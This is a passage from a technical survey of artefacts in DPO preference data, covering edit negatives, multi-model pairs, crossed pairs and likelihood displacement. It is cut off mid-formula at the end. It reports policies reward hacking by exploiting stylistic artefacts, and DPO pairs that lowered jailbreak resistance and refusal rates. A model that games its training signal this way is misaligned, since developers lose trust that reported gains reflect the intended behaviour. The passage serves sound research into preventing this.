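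Suppose a script leaves a double space wherever it deletes a statement, and the original programs contain no double spaces. Every rejected response then has a double space and no chosen response does, so checking for double spaces alone ranks the pairs with an accuracy of 1. A policy could learn to do the same without learning anything about the deleted statements.

The definition also works for counts, such as response length, but the formula with the two frequencies does not. If a script removes one token from programs of 100 to 5,000 tokens, the chosen and rejected responses have almost the same average length. But the rejected response is shorter in every pair, so the accuracy is 1. For edit negatives, a developer should therefore compare counts within each pair, not just averages.

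Measuring each kind of prompt separately is also worthwhile. Suppose that in mathematics 60% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones box the answer, and that these figures are reversed in science. With equal numbers of pairs from each subject, 35% of all chosen responses and 35% of all rejected ones contain a box, so the overall accuracy is 0.5. Within each subject it is 0.75, and the policy can exploit both differences because it sees the prompt.

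A feature can identify the rejected response with high accuracy without being an artefact. In the example from *RAPO-Sol*, the missing owner check identifies the rejected contract, and it is the flaw the developer wants the policy to learn to avoid. Somebody has to decide which features belong to the intended preference. If the intended flaw and an artefact always occur together, the preference labels give DPO no basis for learning to avoid the flaw rather than the artefact.

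### Why more pairs do not help

More data from the same rule largely removes accidental patterns but leaves artefacts as strong as before. In the example with the comment, cases that count against the comment outnumber cases that count in its favour by 50 on average in 100 pairs and by about 50,000 in 100,000 pairs, which is the same share. By contrast, if 30% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses have a feature and the responses are independent, chance alone typically produces a surplus of about 6 in 100 pairs, but only about 200 in 100,000.

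An artefact is worse than random errors in which the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. Random errors weaken the intended signal, and a longer training run can make up for that, but an artefact adds a second signal that grows with the dataset at the same rate as the first.

The accuracy also says something about how quickly DPO picks up a feature. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, note that DPO starts to learn any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected responses at the very first gradient step. The simplest case is a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. All pairs have a weight of one half at the first step, so the weight on feature $f$ moves in proportion to

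$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,|p_w - p_l| = \beta\,\big(\text{Acc}_f - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

At the start of training, a log-linear model learns a feature with an accuracy of 0.75 half as fast as one with an accuracy of 1, and it doesn't learn a feature with an accuracy of 0.5 at all. Real language models are not log-linear, and they probably learn simple features faster than complicated ones. This makes them more likely to learn the wrong feature, because a double space is much simpler than a security hole.

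A feature can also gain weight indirectly, which Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call leakage in *Selective Tie Learning*. For instance, if long responses tend to be more accurate, the policy can use length as a stand-in for accuracy. Both the direct and indirect routes depend only on the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from it won't prevent either.

An easy artefact can also keep the policy from learning the intended feature. Each pair has one margin, and the loss is the same whichever feature produced it. Once the policy has used double spaces to reach a margin of 3, the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped to about 0.05, so DPO has almost stopped learning from the deleted statement.

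*When Hard Negatives Hurt* documents a similar process in search systems, which learn to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Early in training, irrelevant documents written by a language model influenced the system at least as much as real ones. The system then learned to recognize stylistic traces of the language model, and the generated documents' share of the loss fell sharply. They remained harmful because their gradients grew larger while pushing less directly against irrelevant content. Search systems use a different loss from DPO, so this parallel is not direct evidence about DPO.

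Varying the edits helps only if the edited responses don't all share a feature that marks them as edited. Repeated edits are a milder case of the same problem, and Yang and colleagues blame them for the dip in their results at 200 edited programs.

### How far DPO can amplify a feature

The experiment with bold headings by Geng and colleagues shows how DPO affects a feature whose accuracy is 1. Training on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold sections and the rejected one had two raised the model's output from 5.9 sections to 81.1, while training on pairs with equal counts left it almost unchanged. Anything else is unlikely to have caused the rise, because the responses differed in little except the count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model being trained, wrote both responses in each of the 16,384 pairs. Every prompt asked for bold sections, and Geng and colleagues controlled the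 number by telling the model exactly how many to include and checking the result with a script.

Two details limit what the experiment implies for ordinary datasets. The prompts asked for bold sections, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would start using them unasked. Supervised fine-tuning also overshot, raising the average to 24.6 sections after training on responses with nine. But only DPO produced a large increase from examples with fewer sections than the model usually writes.

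Most artefacts are weaker than this and compete with many other differences. A more typical case comes from the same paper's safety tests. Before DPO, Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 90.1 on three benchmarks of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Training on pairs with Qwen 2.5 3B's responses as chosen and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as rejected lowered the score to 74.7. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak, scoring 57.6 to the 1.5B model's 71.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned this difference along with the useful ones.

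This can explain only part of the drop. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 3.2 1B, yet using the 3B model's responses as the preferred ones still lowered the policy's score to 82.0, compared with 79.1 for the original judged data. Much of the drop seems to come from something the datasets share, probably the prompts.

### The case against pairs from two fixed models

Curci and colleagues tested the size rule on the prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the original data, a judge had ranked responses from many models. The researchers instead generated new responses to the same prompts, using only two models at a time. Each DPO run lasted 1,000 steps, with 128 pairs per step, and they chose the training settings using data kept separate from the final tests.

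They first trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on responses from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B. Averaged over seven benchmarks, this data improved three of the models by at most 1.6 percentage points and made the other three worse by up to 3.0 points. The original judged data improved all six, by 0.5 to 3.8 points, and every model did better with it than with the two-model data.

They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the original data was made for, on pairs from five combinations of models. The last column of the table shows the change in OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks.

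| Preference data | Pairs with the longer response chosen | Median difference in length, characters | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |

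The five combinations changed the score by an average of −0.14 points. Length doesn't explain these results. It is an obvious artefact in the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 data, where the preferred response is longer in more than 80% of pairs, but the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length and did no better. Curci and colleagues also used a version of the DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, which reduces the reward for writing more.

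They therefore looked for other artefacts in answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using 11 style features, such as bold text, bullet points, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols. The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one, so guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was 83% for one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100% for another pair of models.

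During training, the policies also learned to rank the two-model pairs correctly more often than the judged pairs, a difference of about 27%, but their benchmark scores didn't improve to match. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy lowers its loss by exploiting artefacts.

The evidence fits their explanation but doesn't establish that the artefacts caused the poor scores. Testing this would require changing the style features and retraining, which they considered impractical for such a varied dataset. The two classifiers cover only mathematics. A style classifier for the judged data might have shown how much style difference a good dataset can tolerate, but they don't report one. Two-model pairs may also be easier for a policy to rank because the gap in quality is wider or more consistent.

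### Why Geng and colleagues found the opposite

These results seem to contradict those of Geng and colleagues, whose two-model pairs matched judged data for both Tülu 3 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Both groups used the same length-normalised loss, so the loss can't explain the difference.

The prompts are unlikely to be the cause, because Geng and colleagues took the prompts for their OLMo 2 result from that model's own preference data, and Curci and colleagues did the same for the 1-billion-parameter version.

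The generators differ more, since Curci and colleagues didn't test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair behind both of the earlier successes. In the dataset built from that pair, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777), whereas they were usually longer in the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 data. Geng and colleagues suspect that their smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Training against endless repetition is useful, but Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, so their policies couldn't learn to avoid it.

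But the generators can't be the whole explanation either. Olmo 3 used Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones, and these pairs raised the average score of its 7-billion-parameter instruct model by 5.7 points. Pairs from the same two generators raised the average of OLMo2-1B-SFT by only 0.67 points. If the generators' artefacts were enough to ruin the data, the Olmo 3 model should have suffered as well.

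The policy's strength relative to the models that wrote the rejected responses may matter more than length. For the two OLMo 2 datasets in the table, the rejected responses came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a further-trained version of the policy. It solves 67% of GSM8K problems, compared with 52% for the policy, so DPO was lowering the probability of responses that were often better than the policy's own. Gemma 2 9B, another source of rejected responses, solves 80%. All three datasets with rejected responses from these two models lowered the policy's score, while both datasets with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B raised it slightly. Geng and colleagues had proposed the same explanation for the two pairs that harmed their policy. The differences in the table are small enough to be chance, but this explanation fits them better than length does.

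Training settings may have contributed too. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the highest they tried, often caused severe losses with two-model data, so they added rates as low as $10^{-8}$. A policy trained at such a low rate hardly changes, which could explain some of the scores near zero. Geng and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 developers in picking the best of five random seeds for their best dataset, so their reported result is a little better than a typical run.

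Lee and colleagues also succeeded with the size rule, using a policy that already reasoned well. Together, the results show that two-model data can fail badly and that small policies are probably at greater risk. They don't show that artefacts are the main reason.

### Tests and repairs

The test that takes the least compute doesn't require a DPO run. A developer lists features that shouldn't matter, such as length, formatting and stock phrases, and measures how accurately each one predicts the preferred response on every kind of prompt. The developer then trains a simple classifier on all the features together. Both responses to a prompt should go in the same training or test split, as Curci and colleagues arranged, because otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising the prompt.

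A list like this covers only the artefacts somebody has thought of. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface patterns. In one set of mathematics comparisons, 86% of the responses containing "let me help you solve this step by step" were chosen ones. In another set, none of the 95 candidate patterns reached statistical significance. That data may have been clean, or it may have contained patterns that the search could not express.

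For some tasks, a stronger test would be to hide the prompt from a classifier that reads the full text. Nobody can tell whether an ARC grid is correct without seeing the puzzle, so a classifier given only the two grids should do no better than chance. If it does, it has probably found traces of the edit, such as the scattered cells left by added noise. This proposed test wouldn't work for smart contracts, where a missing check is visible in the code.

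**Controls.** Other tests require extra DPO runs, such as one with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. If a score rises with the normal order and falls with the reverse, the contrast between the responses caused the changes. Both the bold sections and Olmo 3's habit of giving in to users followed this pattern. However, when Lee and colleagues used incorrect answers as the chosen responses and correct ones as the rejected, the policy's mathematics score still rose. A gain with the normal order therefore doesn't prove that the policy learned to prefer correct answers.

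The other control removes the intended difference and keeps everything else, as in the pairs with three bold sections on each side. For a negative made by editing, the control would be a harmless edit that leaves the same trace. If training on it changes the policy as much as training on the harmful edit does, the policy has learned the trace.

To fix this, a script that deletes an important statement from the rejected program could also delete an unused one from the chosen program. Both programs would then be shorter than the original and contain the same double space. The artefact would be equally common on both sides, so using it to pick the chosen program would give an accuracy of 1/2 from the start. This takes almost no extra work if harmless edits are easy to find, but it is untested for DPO.

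The closest method with experimental support adds pairs called ties, in which neither response is better. Moya and colleagues make one by changing the style of a chosen response and leaving its substance alone. They then choose at random which version to label as preferred. If $m$ is the policy's margin on the tie, the average loss over both orders is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

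The loss on a tied pair is lowest at $m = 0$, where the policy is indifferent between the two versions. Its gradient is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, which is 0 at a margin of zero, 0.46 at a margin of 1 and 0.91 at a margin of 3. Ties therefore have no effect at the first step of DPO, when the margin is zero. They correct the policy only after it has begun to rely on the artefact, whereas harmless edits on both sides should prevent that reliance.

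Ties with a margin near zero waste computation, so Moya and colleagues first train a policy on the ordinary pairs and then keep the ties with the largest margins. Measuring a margin only requires running the policy and the reference model on both responses. In simple models, neural networks and language models, selecting ties by margin reduced reliance on artefacts about as much as selecting them at random, but with fewer ties. Their proof that selecting the largest margins is best assumes a log-linear policy and normally distributed differences in style.

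**Reversing the pairs that differ only in style.** Yamamoto and Kawahara used preference pairs to teach a model new facts. The chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own answer, which they assumed would usually be wrong. But about two thirds of the model's answers agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in length and wording. Ordinary DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy.

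Their repair uses a judge to find the pairs with no factual difference, then swaps the chosen and rejected responses in them. If a share $p$ of pairs has a real factual difference, the swapped pairs get a weight of $p/(1-p)$, which is 1/2 when $p = 1/3$. In that case, one of every three pairs pushes the policy towards the reference style and the other two push it away at half strength, so the style signals cancel. Accuracy improved after this repair.

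The cancellation holds only on average and only at the start of training, and it assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair. The token that marks the end of a response appears in every reference answer, and swapping most of the pairs taught the model not to produce it, so the model repeated itself endlessly. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore had to leave that token out of the loss. Running a judge on every pair also removes most of the saving from using a rule.

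Correcting wrong labels wouldn't help here, because an edit negative can have the right label and still carry an artefact. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct a larger set of machine labels for training image generators. Its correction is zero wherever the machine label is already right, so it would not change how these pairs are used in training.

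A developer who builds pairs from different models can use more than two models. If the chosen model uses bullet points more often than the rejected model in some pairings and less often in others, the differences partly cancel across the dataset. Suppose the differences in three pairings are +60, −40 and +10 percentage points. Guessing the chosen response from bullet use alone would have an accuracy of 0.80 on the first pairing. On an equal mixture of all three, the average difference is 10 points and the accuracy falls to 0.55.

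Curci and colleagues tested two mixtures without a judge. One combined models from the earlier experiments. The other used nine models, grouped into three tiers by benchmark scores because size is a poor guide to quality across model families. In each pair, the chosen response came from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

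| Policy | Average of single pairs | Earlier models, mixed | Nine models in tiers | Many models, with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The tiers helped three of the four policies, but closed only between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to the judged data. Part of that gain may come from a wider difference in quality rather than from variety, because the new mixture added rejected responses from weak models such as Qwen2 0.5B. Mixing the earlier models is a cleaner test of variety, and it also helped three policies, though by less than 0.4 points each.

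Mixing also leaves some artefacts. The best models wrote only chosen responses and the worst wrote only rejected ones, so any trait the best models share still predicts which response was chosen. Only the three models in the middle tier wrote both kinds.

### Choosing the rejected response under another prompt

Every repair so far tries to balance features between chosen and rejected responses. Using the same response in both roles balances them exactly. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from responses that fail an instruction but would suit a slightly different one. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points and the model writes a good answer with three. That answer should lose to a corrected version under the original prompt but win under a prompt that asks for three.

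They train on both pairs and call the combination a crossed pair. Each response is chosen once and rejected once, so any feature of the response text alone is equally common among chosen and rejected responses and predicts which one is chosen with an accuracy of exactly 1/2. The policy can rank both pairs correctly only by comparing each response with the prompt.

Building the pairs took several steps:

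1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model in training, wrote three responses to each of 2,000 prompts with checkable instructions. Of these 6,000 responses, 3,420 followed some instructions but not all.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a hint about what was wrong, and the student model wrote a corrected version. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs, with the correction chosen.
3. For failures that were coherent, true and complete, Gemini wrote a new prompt that the failed response satisfied.
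4. Gemini then checked that the failed response really was the better one under the new prompt. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed.

Wang and colleagues used 146 held-out crossed pairs to test what the policy had learned. They measured how often DPO had shifted the policy towards the right response under each prompt. The table shows the effect of adding different kinds of pairs to the 1,443 ordinary ones.

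| Training data | Right order, original prompt | Right order, new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 pairs with mechanically reversed instructions | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Plus 282 reversed pairs with new prompts | 100.0% | 62.3% |

After training on ordinary pairs alone, the policy still preferred the corrected version in 93% of cases where that version was the wrong answer to the prompt. It had learned to avoid a kind of response regardless of the prompt. Its average output on one benchmark also grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, perhaps because a longer response has more chances to satisfy an instruction. When training included the crossed pairs, the average was 2,565 tokens.

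The duplicates show that extra training doesn't explain the improvement. Mechanically reversing the instructions, much as Huang and colleagues do, helped less than writing a prompt to fit the whole response. In another control, Wang and colleagues kept the reversed pairs but shuffled the new prompts among them. The shuffled pairs undid some of the damage that the ordinary pairs had caused in long conversations. But they lowered the score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 34.4 to 33.2, whereas the correct prompts raised it to 35.5.

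Even after the improvement, the average margin on the new prompts was barely above zero, so the policy was close to indifferent. One reason may be that only 282 of the 1,443 ordinary pairs had a reversed partner. A feature that marked every failed response would still identify the rejected one in 84% of the 1,725 pairs. Adding more reversed pairs isn't an easy solution, because raising their number from about 20% to 30% of the ordinary pairs lowered the IFBench score to 32.8.

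The evidence for the new prompts themselves is better. Human reviewers who saw only a new prompt and the two responses agreed with the reversed order in 99% of 200 cases. When a different model, Kimi-K2.6, generated the new prompts, the share in the right order still rose, from 9.3% to 61.6%.

This repair takes far more compute than a script, with about 2,500 calls to the stronger model to build 1,725 pairs, on top of the sampling. Wang and colleagues also exclude factual errors and unsafe responses, since no honest prompt makes a false statement the better answer. Similarly, a contract without its owner check would be the better answer only if the user wanted anyone to be able to withdraw all its funds, and few developers would want to train a model to write that.

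ARC puzzles may be a better fit. When Yang and colleagues rewrite a puzzle's program to keep the smallest object instead of the largest, the rejected grid is the correct answer to a different puzzle. Running the rewritten program on the example inputs would produce examples for that puzzle, where the chosen and rejected grids could be swapped. This method would make crossed pairs by rule, without a judge or a stronger model, but it is also untested.

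## How different the rejected response should be

Crossed pairs remove artefacts by using each response as both chosen and rejected. A simpler protection is to make the two responses nearly the same, since a feature they share can't predict which one is chosen. But the policy scores both responses with the same parameters, so the more alike they are, the harder it is to lower the probability of one without lowering the other's. A small edit, which leaves DPO very little to learn by mistake, may therefore also make the chosen response less likely.

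### The case for close pairs

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested the effect of keeping the rejected response close to the chosen one, using a method called CLAIR. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, and GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model, improves the answer with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. In one example, the policy counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three, and the revision corrected the number but kept the outline of the answer. CLAIR needs no judge to score the pair, but it isn't cheap, because the strong model has to write a full answer for every prompt.

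They compared CLAIR with other ways of building pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. For the on-policy judged pairs, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two responses from the policy. In a control called Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo answered each prompt from scratch, and its answer was always preferred to the policy's. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, but only in CLAIR did it write them by revising the policy's responses.

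They also tried a different loss, APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, whereas APO-zero's loss has a separate term for each. The term for the chosen response always pushes its probability up, whatever happens to the rejected one.

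The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The policy started at about 41% on both. Each run made 18 passes through the data and was tested after each one, so the table gives both the best result and the average.

| Pairs | Loss | June 2024 questions, best | Average | August 2024 questions, best | Average |
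|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| CLAIR | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| On-policy, judged | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 |
| On-policy, judged | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
| Stronger Preferred | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| Stronger Preferred, chosen responses only | Supervised fine-tuning | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 |

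DPO on the Stronger Preferred pairs made the policy worse at every checkpoint. Supervised fine-tuning on the same stronger-model answers raised the score, so the answers themselves were not at fault. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame the many irrelevant differences between two answers written independently. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses changed similarly during training under CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, so likelihood displacement is unlikely to explain why only Stronger Preferred did harm. Geng and colleagues also found harm when they paired 72B with 32B responses, but it was a different kind of harm, because both responses in their pairs were much better than the policy's own.

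Whether CLAIR beat judged pairs depended on the loss. On the June questions, plain DPO barely improved with CLAIR, while APO-zero produced the largest gain in the study. On the August questions, the two losses' best scores were within a point of each other. The "best" columns overstate every method's performance because they report the checkpoint that scored highest on the test itself, but APO-zero on CLAIR still has the highest average on both sets of questions.

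A third loss, APO-down, is designed to lower the probability of both responses, and to lower the rejected one's more. On CLAIR, it reduced the average score by 5.22 points in June and 3.61 in August. When the chosen responses are better than what the policy writes, lowering their probability is evidently harmful. But APO-down was the best loss for judged pairs whose chosen responses mostly came from models weaker than the policy.

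CLAIR's revisions make substantial changes. On average, the two responses in a pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two independent samples from the policy and 24% for Stronger Preferred. Their average edit distance was still 1,108 single-character changes. The revision of the restaurant answer added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and DPO on CLAIR lengthened the policy's answers by 966 characters, compared with 341 for the judged pairs. The experiment therefore supports using moderately close pairs, but it provides little evidence about pairs as close as RAPO-Sol's one-line edits.

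A smaller experiment isolates closeness better. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, trained Chinese-language models to practise conversation with autistic children. The models tended to praise a child's wrong answer or follow the child off the topic, whereas a therapist would calmly repeat the question. GPT-4.1 made each pair by editing a model's reply, either correcting this fault to make the chosen response or adding it to a good reply to make the rejected one. After DPO on 912 such pairs, 86.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies avoided the fault, compared with 84.1% when GPT-4.1 was not told to keep its changes small. Small changes also did better under each of the other four losses, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. With 182 test cases, each gain amounts to two to eight replies, so the consistent direction is more persuasive than the size.

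The same DPO run also damaged the model's writing. The average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 17.8, and the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. The model had become much less likely to produce the token that ends a reply. Lai and colleagues traced the damage to text shared by the two responses in a pair, where DPO was supposed to change nothing.

### What happens to the shared text

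*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) argues that pairs with a small edit distance cause likelihood displacement, and analyses responses that differ in a single token. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma et al., 2026) makes a similar argument for nearly identical data records.

Suppose the chosen program contains `amount <= balance` and the rejected one contains `amount < balance`, with everything else the same. Let $c$ be the text before the change, $a$ and $b$ the two tokens that differ, and $m$ their position. The difference in log-probability is then

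$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x,c)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x,c)} + \sum_{t>m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,c,a,\dots)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,c,b,\dots)}$$

The tokens before the change cancel in the DPO loss, as they do in RAPO-Sol's pairs. DPO therefore doesn't train the policy on them, and the loss stays the same if an update happens to make the opening of the program less likely.

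At the changed token, DPO raises the probability of `<=` relative to `<`, as intended, but the gain can be tiny. If the policy already gave `<=` a probability of 0.9, that token's log-probability can rise by at most about 0.1 nats.

The later tokens are the same in both responses, but the policy reads them after `<=` in the chosen response and after `<` in the rejected one. Suppose the policy gives the next token, `balance`, a probability of 0.95 after `<=` and 0.80 after `<`. It computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient that makes it more likely raises its score in proportion to $1-p$, and the gradient that makes it less likely lowers its score by the same amount. The chosen response therefore raises the score of `balance` in proportion to 0.05, while the rejected response lowers it in proportion to 0.20. If the network represents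 the two contexts almost identically, both changes apply to nearly the same score, which falls in proportion to the difference, 0.15. The token then becomes less likely even in the correct program, because the policy was more confident about it there.

A loss of 0.001 nats on each of 500 later tokens adds up to 0.5 nats, five times the maximum possible gain on `<=`. This argument implies that an edit near the start of a long response is riskier than the same edit near the end. The calculation covers only a small step and assumes nearly identical contexts. If the edit changes what ought to come next, the network is probably more likely to represent the contexts differently, and the pushes interfere less.

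Displacement can also happen with pairs that aren't nearly identical. When Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary judged pairs, the probabilities of both responses fell. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern in a small model trained on human preferences.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, explain why it tends to get worse as training continues. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, divided by its slope with respect to the chosen one's, has size

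$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

When the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen one's. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, the chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely, as probability moved to responses that appeared in no pair. Yan and colleagues expect this to happen less when the policy wrote the rejected response, because that response starts out fairly likely. An edit negative often starts out unlikely, since a well-trained policy would seldom make the scripted mistake.

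### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this displacement benign if those other responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. It would be benign, for example, if a correct program lost probability to the same program with different spacing.

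"Unintentional Unalignment" reports catastrophic likelihood displacement in training on a single prompt, which asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and much of that probability moved to "Yes". One-word responses have no later tokens, so the argument about shared text can't be the whole explanation.

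The effect of a preference pair also depends on how the model represents words. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by taking the inner product of this vector with its internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose, for illustration, that the first coordinate measures agreement and the second measures emphasis. Let "No" be (−1, 0), "Never" (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" (1, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the direction is (0.2, −1), which points slightly towards agreement because "Never" is the more negative word. A step in this direction changes the tokens' scores in proportion to their inner products with it, which are −1.24 for "Never", −0.2 for "No" and +0.2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

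Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. They sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had a judge label each one as a refusal or non-refusal. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Since the model already refused most such requests, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. DPO on these pairs nevertheless cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. These pairs were sampled and ranked, so using a judge does not prevent the problem.

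Two refusals can have few words in common and still be nearly the same response as far as the model is concerned. Conversely, "I can help" and "I can't help" differ by only a couple of characters but lead to very different continuations. To measure the kind of similarity that matters, Razin and colleagues use hidden states, the vectors that the model computes from the text so far in order to predict the next token. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen response and $S_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Their score, CHES, is

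$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score means greater similarity and, by their analysis, more displacement. To test this, they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, medium and high scores. When the pairs were grouped by CHES, displacement followed exactly the predicted order, with the chosen responses becoming more likely in the low-scoring groups and less likely in the high-scoring ones. Edit distance did not usefully predict displacement, and the chosen responses became more likely in most of the groups sorted by it.

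This result weakens the general claim that a small edit distance causes displacement, but it doesn't show that rejected responses made by editing the chosen one avoid displacement. Pairs of separately written UltraFeedback responses rarely differ by one token, so the test didn't cover the small differences to which the token-by-token argument applies.

CHES also tends to rise with the length of the rejected response, because nearly all hidden states in current models have positive inner products with each other. By this measure, a script that deletes text should cause less displacement than one that inserts text. But deletion also makes the rejected responses shorter, so a developer who chooses it to lower the score may teach the model to prefer longer responses. For filtering, Razin and colleagues use a version of CHES that corrects for length.

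DPO on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and doesn't require a judge. Edit negatives take almost no effort to make, so discarding 85% or more of the pairs could still be practical.

### Losses that protect the chosen response

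The simplest way to change the loss while keeping the same pairs is to add a supervised fine-tuning term, weighted by a constant $\alpha$, that trains the policy to give the chosen response a high probability. In the safety experiment, this term prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering raised the refusal rate more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that with such a term, the chosen responses' rewards ($\beta\rho$) stayed within 0.08 of zero while the rejected responses' rewards fell to −14.2. That study had no run without the term, so the chosen responses' rewards might have stayed near zero anyway.

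Cho and colleagues object that the term can dominate training. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does. For edit negatives, the chosen responses may also be examples the policy already saw in supervised fine-tuning, so training it to imitate them further risks overfitting.

**DPO-Positive**, the loss from the Smaug paper, intervenes only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start:

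$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_\theta(x,y_w))\big]\Big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, if the chosen response has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 5, there is no penalty and the loss is 0.40, as in ordinary DPO. If the chosen response has lost 3 nats and the rejected one has lost 10, the gap is still 7 and ordinary DPO still gives 0.40, but a penalty of 15 reduces the gap to −8 and raises the loss to 1.17. The penalty also protects the opening shared by both responses in an edited pair. Once the chosen response has lost probability, the opening's tokens no longer cancel, because they count $1+\lambda$ times on the chosen side and only once on the rejected side.

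Cho and colleagues point out that DPO-Positive turns back into DPO as soon as the chosen response has recovered. The policy can then go back to lowering the loss simply by suppressing the rejected response. Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the policy can gain in this way. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, $\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\lambda$ now lies between 0 and 1. The margin becomes

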